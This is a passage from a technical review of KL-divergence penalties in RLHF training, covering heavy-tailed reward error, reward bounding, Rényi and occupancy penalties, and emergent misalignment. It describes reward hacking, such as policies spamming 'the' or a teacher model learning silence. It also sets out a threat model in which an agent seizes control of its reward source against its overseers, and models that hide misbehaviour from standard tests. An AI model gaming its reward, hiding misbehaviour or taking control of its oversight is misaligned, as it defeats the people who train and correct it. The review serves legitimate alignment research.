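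They also searched for high-scoring token sequences directly, using a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best one scored 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token, which is roughly as improbable as random text. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama. Using the printed numbers, its gain would be 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019 points. The paper gives 0.0257, which is the result if the second number is negative, so a minus sign is probably missing. Either gain is very small for that much divergence. A policy that kept only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's responses would also be about 13 nats from Llama.

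*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) provides similar evidence. For each of two partial answers, the upper tail of 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 was close to a normal distribution's.

Samples of this size provide little information about very rare responses. A sample of 30,000 would have only a 3% chance of containing the one-in-a-million response from the example. Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check that their estimates were stable. In Zhou's study of toxicity scores, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the effect nearly vanished with 30,000. So the tests are reasonable evidence that these reward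 models don't give enormous scores to ordinary text, but weak evidence about what a policy might find after millions of attempts.

### Error that depends on quality

If reward models have light tails, the theorems do not explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are not independent, meaning that whatever makes a response score too high may also make it bad. The two alternatives they mention are that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models have heavier tails than open ones.

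Even slight dependence between a response's quality and the reward model's error can limit how much selecting for high scores improves quality. In a counterexample from the paper, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, with a standard deviation of 2 for middling responses (quality between −1 and 1) and no error for the rest. As the selected scores rise, average quality approaches only 1, the top of the middling band, although the paper gives the limit as 0. A score of 6, for example, is much more likely to come from a large error on a middling response than from a quality of 6, and middling responses with a quality close to 1 need the smallest error. If the same error affected every response, average quality would rise without limit, so making the reward model more accurate on the best responses limits the quality that selection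 can reach.

Under a KL penalty, a similar dependence can leave quality worse than it started. Suppose half the reference's answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. This reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, close to the accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured for theirs. Tilting a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s multiplies its total weight by exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)), which gives these shares for the best policy:

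| β | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reference | 50% |
| 1.25 | 60% |
| 0.625 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% |

As β shrinks, the spread comes to matter more than the mean. The errors here are all normally distributed with mean zero, and the KL penalty works as designed.

Real scores often have this pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had a larger variance. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved that best-of-n sampling can do worse than a random pick when reward error is normal and its variance is largest for poor responses. One simulated reward model failed this way even though it ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. In public collections of real model answers, though, they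 found that such failures were rare and confined to code generation. This is only mildly reassuring for RLHF, because best-of-n with a modest n applies much less optimization pressure than long reinforcement learning.

Work on Goodhart's law in general reaches a compatible conclusion about tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The harm can be unlimited if the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and reports that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error both have light tails. This seems to contradict the counterexample above, but the two may be compatible if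 the 2025 paper classifies effects as the 2024 paper does, by the correlation between measure and goal among the top scores. That correlation shrinks toward zero both with independent normal error and in the counterexample, but average quality rises without limit in the first case and never exceeds 1 in the second.

### Why a cap on divergence is not enough

Kwa and colleagues argue that holding the divergence fixed, with a hard cap or a target-KL controller, makes a bad outcome likely when error is heavy-tailed. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Under a cap, it can offset the divergence from more extreme exploits by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it much less than exploiting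 less often does.

Suppose the KL budget is 6 nats and quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By the square-root law, using the sixth nat to improve quality adds about 0.3 points. Using it on the 100,000-point response instead raises that response's probability to 9.5% and the average proxy reward by about 9,500 points. If the policy uses all 6 nats on this exploit, the exploit makes up 48% of its output, and with a 10-nat budget it can reach 76%. The policy that exploits once in 1,000 attempts uses only 0.006 nats, which is so far below either budget that a controller would lower β.

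Kwa and colleagues tried this with PPO on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as true quality, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the response contained the word "the". The training code adjusted β to hold the divergence at 0.5 nats. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The error was artificial, and Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result. They don't report the divergence the run reached, so the adjustments to β may have failed to hold it at 0.5 nats.

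### Bounded scores

Bounding each response's score also bounds the gain. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy at a divergence of D nats from the reference can raise the expected score by at most √(D/2), which is about 0.05 at 0.0059 nats. The policy in the example would gain only 0.001.

Bounding the reward doesn't make a small β safe. With scores between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply the odds of one response over another by up to e^(1/β). Suppose a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy and wrongly scores 1 while everything else scores 0. Tilting raises its probability to about 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. Most published RLHF coefficients are 0.05 or lower. The bound also has to apply to each response. If a developer caps only the average reward, a policy can nearly reach the cap through rare extreme responses, leaving little reward to gain from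 improving the others.

In practice, the method of bounding the reward matters a great deal. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its responses with those of the SFT model.

| Treatment of the reward | Responses preferred to the SFT model's |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
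| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference response's score | 70.8% |

These win rates are adjusted for length. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of the score is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference's. Clipping may have failed because its ceiling depends on the running mean and so rises with the policy's scores.

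Bounding rewards also has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks. Financial returns can be extreme, and clipped rewards would penalize the largest losses no more than losses at the clipping threshold.

### Divergences that weigh rare outliers more

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests another remedy, which is to replace the KL divergence with a limit on how many times more likely any response can become. With a limit of 10, the 100,000-point response could add only 0.9 points to the average reward. But a useful skill that the reference policy displays 1% of the time could appear at most 10% of the time.

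Rényi divergence is less drastic. It has an order α, and for α above 1 it is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log E[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)]

where the average is over the policy's responses. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. The policy that writes the 100,000-point response once in 1,000 attempts has a KL divergence of 0.0059 nats, but a Rényi divergence of 0.69 nats at order 2 and 4.6 nats at order 4. A policy that learns to solve every time a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts, by keeping only the reference's correct answers, is 6.9 nats away at every order. So Rényi divergence charges much more for a rare outlier without charging more for that kind of wholesale improvement.

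The gain in average reward is at most the standard deviation of the reference's rewards times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio minus 1. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this divergence to prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. The limit depends on how well proxy and true reward correlate under the reference. In the paper's RLHF experiment, the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties was small. True reward was 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training with no penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, and the KL result varied by 0.27 between random seeds.

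Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested Rényi penalties on heavy-tailed rewards, where they should matter most. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the measure of true quality. The small model's scores appeared light-tailed, so they made them heavy-tailed by raising each to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. As the policy moved away from the reference, true quality rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

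In a second experiment, training itself produced the heavy tail. The policy passed raw tokens to the reward model, so nonsense could earn abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier, and an independent reward model's rating rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties, the rating levelled off. This matters for the earlier tests because a reward model whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary text may give heavy-tailed scores once a policy is optimized against it.

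In both experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the coefficient to 1 for every penalty. A policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty is stronger at the same coefficient. A KL coefficient of 1 is also very weak against scores in the hundreds or thousands. Some of the Rényi penalty's advantage may therefore come from its strength. A comparison with larger KL coefficients would have tested this.

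## Unfamiliar situations and behaviour the reference fails to rule out

In the heavy-tailed cases, the reward model's scores caused the problem, but the reference policy can also cause problems. Developers penalise divergence from it because they trust the people whose behaviour it learned to predict. But the reference is only a model of those people, and it assigns some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable policy can build its whole behaviour on such actions while keeping its KL divergence from the reference small.

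### The person, the imitator and the policy

The argument involves a trusted person or group, an imitator and a policy. The person only has to reliably avoid some particular bad outcome. The imitator is a model that predicts what the person would do, and it serves as the reference. Reinforcement learning produces the policy. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the imitator, but developers want the policy to stay close to the person.

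Suppose the only choice is whether to commit some harmful act. The person being imitated never does it, the imitator assigns it a probability of 1%, and the policy does it half the time.

| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(person‖imitator) | 0.01 |
| KL(policy‖imitator) | 1.61 |
| KL(policy‖person) | infinite |

The imitator is an excellent model of the person by the usual measure, and the policy is well within a KL budget of 10 nats, yet the policy constantly does something the person never does. In a more extreme example from Cohen and colleagues, the policy is identical to the imitator, so the KL penalty is zero, but the policy's divergence from the person is still infinite.

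An imitator may give 1% probability to an act that the person it imitates never commits. Better imitation training does little to remove this 1%, because training minimises KL(person‖imitator), and the 1% adds only 0.01 nats to that. Some leftover probability is also reasonable, since a careful observer who has watched someone face a situation 100 times without committing the act still can't put the chance of it much below 1%.

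### Why simple behaviour is cheap

Cohen and colleagues' argument has four premises:

- In a situation unlike its training data, a careful imitator has to leave some probability on acts the person would never do, because the data do not rule them out.
- Reinforcement learning can find those acts and make them much more common if they score well.
- Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, meaning that a short computer program can describe them.
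- A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

If all four conditions hold, a policy can reach nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence of a few nats from the reference. This matters most when such a high reward is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world and could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of whatever issues the reward, against the wishes of the people in charge.

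They prove a version of the argument for an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. They show that, once some event happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from then on and whose total divergence from the imitator stays under a fixed limit. The limit depends on a constant and on the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the new event and the target level of reward. It does not depend on how the person behaves or on how long the agent keeps acting.

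The proof takes any program that predicts the person and adds a clause to it: if the new event has happened, pursue reward, and otherwise carry on as before. Because the event has never happened, the original program and the altered one fit the past equally well, and no amount of past data can favour one over the other. If the clause adds Δ bits, the altered program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Doing this for every program shows that the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the person suddenly starting to pursue reward. A policy that does so therefore diverges by at most Δ × log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. (The paper divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit.)

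A policy can copy the imitator exactly, with no KL divergence, until something new happens, and then use its whole KL budget.

### Why more data barely helps

In the theorem, more training data does little to tighten the limit, even though it makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations. The amount of data matters only through the new event, which has to be something that has not happened yet. As the record of past events grows, the simplest event still to come takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is slower than any computable function that grows without bound. For example, reaching a particular time step counts as an event. After a billion steps, step 10^10 is still to come, and its description takes only a few symbols.

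They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that this method formalises very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about systems that reason more and more carefully. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish how much probability a real language model assigns to a person abruptly changing character. The idealised imitator gives that possibility some weight because it considers every program, but a neural network might give it far more or far less.

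Cohen and colleagues call the constant in the limit small, about the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If all this code came to 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, the limit would be 693 nats. That is far more than developers usually allow in one response, but it covers the agent's entire lifetime. An agent allowed 20 nats per response could exceed it by the 35th response.

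Replacing KL with another measure of distance can permit behaviour that KL would rule out. Total variation distance, roughly the amount of probability that has moved, lets a policy put 1% on the highest-scoring act for a penalty of 0.01, even if a perfect copy of the person would never do it. The KL penalty would be infinite if the reference gave that act zero probability.

### A teacher that stops talking

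To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

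They first tried a fixed penalty but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. So they built the limit into the policy. At each token the policy chooses how much of its remaining budget to use, and the code mixes its proposed probabilities with the reference's until the divergence matches that amount. The budget for a whole conversation rose gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

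The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many more of them fit into 256 tokens. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of the budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. The base model then assigned a higher probability to silence, so further empty turns added almost no KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that switch, and the policy only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

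GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the untrained base model the better teacher in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 88.7% with the 20-nat policy. It preferred the 10-nat policy to the 20-nat one 82.3% of the time.

These figures come from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. The team discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its policy had not learned to earn much reward, so the results cover only runs where optimisation succeeded. The results also don't compare the KL limit with having no limit, and the reward was poor to begin with.

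It is harder to establish whether the person would also have allowed the silence, since the "person" here is whoever wrote Mixtral's training text. By Cohen and colleagues' rough calculation, a policy within 10 nats of the reference can always do something that the reference does once in e^10, or about 22,000, attempts. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from the real data, although it is at most 10 nats from the model of that data.

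Nobody counted such conversations, and web text contains things that look like silent dialogue, such as worksheets with blanks after each speaker's name. The base model may be reproducing a real pattern. Even so, the KL budget was meant to keep the policy close to how a teacher talks, and it did not.

### Longer conversations

Cohen and colleagues also continued training with conversations of 512 tokens and the same limits on total divergence. Although this halved the divergence allowed per token, the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Switching to silence adds to the divergence only once, much like the decisive opening words in reasoning models, and in a longer conversation more of the text comes after the switch. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token.

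The experiment supports most of the argument. The reference policy gave some probability to silence, and reinforcement learning found and amplified it. The experiment did not test the premise that strategies with nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. Silence is simple, but it scored well only because of how this classifier treats empty text. Maximising a reward that requires a complicated strategy might take many more nats of KL divergence. The experiment also contained no event that was new in the theorem's sense.

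### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps the models of the person being imitated that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the models it considers possible. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the system stops and asks a person.

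Suppose three equally plausible models of a teacher remain:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Silence | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

A policy that is always silent is 3 nats from the average but infinitely far from the pessimistic imitator. As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an act more probability than the person does, so a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

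The method's first drawback is how often it may interrupt to ask for help. An earlier theorem guarantees that the chance of asking falls toward zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but the decline can be slow. A chance that fell as t^−0.4, where t is the number of steps so far, would satisfy the theorem and still mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The method also requires too much computation to run, and nobody has a practical approximation, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

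The remedy also limits what the system can achieve. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper, objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar methods, so someone might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it were nothing like the ones they would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their aim as decent performance above human level without catastrophe.

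A follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), changes the agent's expectations about reward instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the Bayesian agent also considers a very large loss possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has a lot to lose and little to gain from untried schemes, so it avoids them.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

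Even a perfect reference can fail to constrain outcomes if the penalty applies to each action separately. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference at every step, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

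Researchers have compared the usual KL penalty on actions with a penalty on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They estimated the occupancy penalty with a separate network trained to distinguish situations reached by the learned policy from those reached by the reference policy.

| Training in the glucose simulator | True reward, thousands |
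|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

With the best coefficient found, the penalty on actions prevented the disaster but left the policy no better than the reference. The penalty on situations recovered most of the possible improvement.

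Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no ordinary penalty can guarantee against harm here, whatever its strength and whichever of a broad family of divergences it uses. In their four-state counterexample, roughly, a machine runs until its operator slips and breaks it permanently. The reference slips in 1% of steps and the trained policy in 2%, a divergence of 0.004 nats per step. In runs that average 100 steps, the share of time that the machine works falls from 50% to 33%. If the proxy reward is mistakenly higher when the machine is broken, the policy gains a lot of proxy reward for very little divergence. The proxy and the true reward agree in the other two states, so the proxy still looks reasonable on the reference's behaviour.

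Averaging the divergence over steps makes this problem look worse than summing it would. Summed over a whole run, the policy's extra slips add about 0.13 nats, which is small enough to limit how much any outcome can change. But proxy reward builds up at every step after the machine breaks. In a 100-step run the gain is about 33 points, so β would have to be around 250 to cancel it.

Ordinary chatbot training avoids the difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a KL penalty on tokens is the same as one on whole texts, because each text corresponds to exactly one sequence of tokens and nothing random happens between tokens. This equivalence no longer holds when a model uses tools or talks to people over many turns, because the same situation can arise in many ways and the environment adds randomness.

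### Prompts the penalty never sees

The KL penalty is an average over the training prompts, so a policy could in principle match the reference on all of them and behave differently on other prompts. Training is unlikely to produce such a policy, because the updates are also computed from the training prompts. But every prompt uses the same parameters, so a change that improves mathematics answers may also alter replies to medical questions. If two changes raise the reward equally and cause equal divergence on the training prompts, the objective is the same for both, even if one affects only mathematics answers and the other affects answers on every subject.

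Rare training prompts have nearly the same problem, because even a large divergence on them barely changes the average.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. On prompts likely to draw out offensive text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the original models, 31.4% after GRPO and 41.9% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The models trained with GRPO also agreed with stereotypes more often. When the system prompt explicitly forbade toxic text, the score after GRPO was still 20.9%, against 13.5% for the original models. Larger shifts, measured by KL divergence on such prompts, often went with worse behaviour. The study shows that training for reasoning can cause unintended changes in behaviour, but it does not show how much of this a stronger KL penalty would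 have prevented.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found much smaller effects from reinforcement learning than Kini and colleagues did. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested them on 15 measures such as refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and flattery. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points and GRPO by 1.53. They describe their GRPO training as anchored by KL, but they have no version without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. The two studies' results may differ because adapting a model to one task changes it less than turning it into a reasoning model does.

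Elcock and colleagues did vary the penalty in supervised fine-tuning, for two of the models:

| KL coefficient | Average shift, percentage points | Scores clearly shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

A penalty during training on mathematics or code partly protects behaviour elsewhere, though halving the shift required a large coefficient. The penalty also reversed improvements. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for supervised fine-tuning, with divergence on held-out data falling almost steadily as the coefficient rose.

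The strongest evidence that protection carries over to unfamiliar situations comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, or on insecure code. Without a penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 4% and 26% of the time, depending on the data. A KL penalty computed only on the training data reduced these rates by about 91%, to between 0.4% and 2.2%.

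The penalty also blocked some legitimate learning. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic symbols, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the new rules with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0% or 1% with the penalty, no better than before training. The penalty did not impair learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a short period of unpenalised training brought the general misalignment back.

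How well protection carries over to new prompts may depend on how similar they are to the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested models on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site and found that a prompt's distance from the training data, measured in the original model's internal activations, predicted how evil the answers became. Exploits of a flawed reward can also carry over. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a weaker judge exploited that judge's errors on test prompts at every KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1.

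Developers can also compute the penalty on prompts other than the ones that earn reward. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain its own behaviour and added a KL penalty on general chat prompts to 1% of the training samples. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods and found that simply mixing examples of aligned behaviour into the training data was not enough. A KL penalty on those examples did better than more complicated methods, although every method traded some new ability for alignment.

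A KL penalty computed on a separate set of prompts preserves the reference's behaviour only on similar prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that give acceptable answers to standard test questions but misbehave when the prompt contains cues from their harmful training data. Ordinary chat prompts would rarely contain such cues, so a penalty computed on them could stay near zero while the misbehaviour remained. On prompts unlike the reference's training data, the reference's own probabilities are unreliable, so even a penalty computed on those prompts would only keep the policy close to an unreliable distribution.
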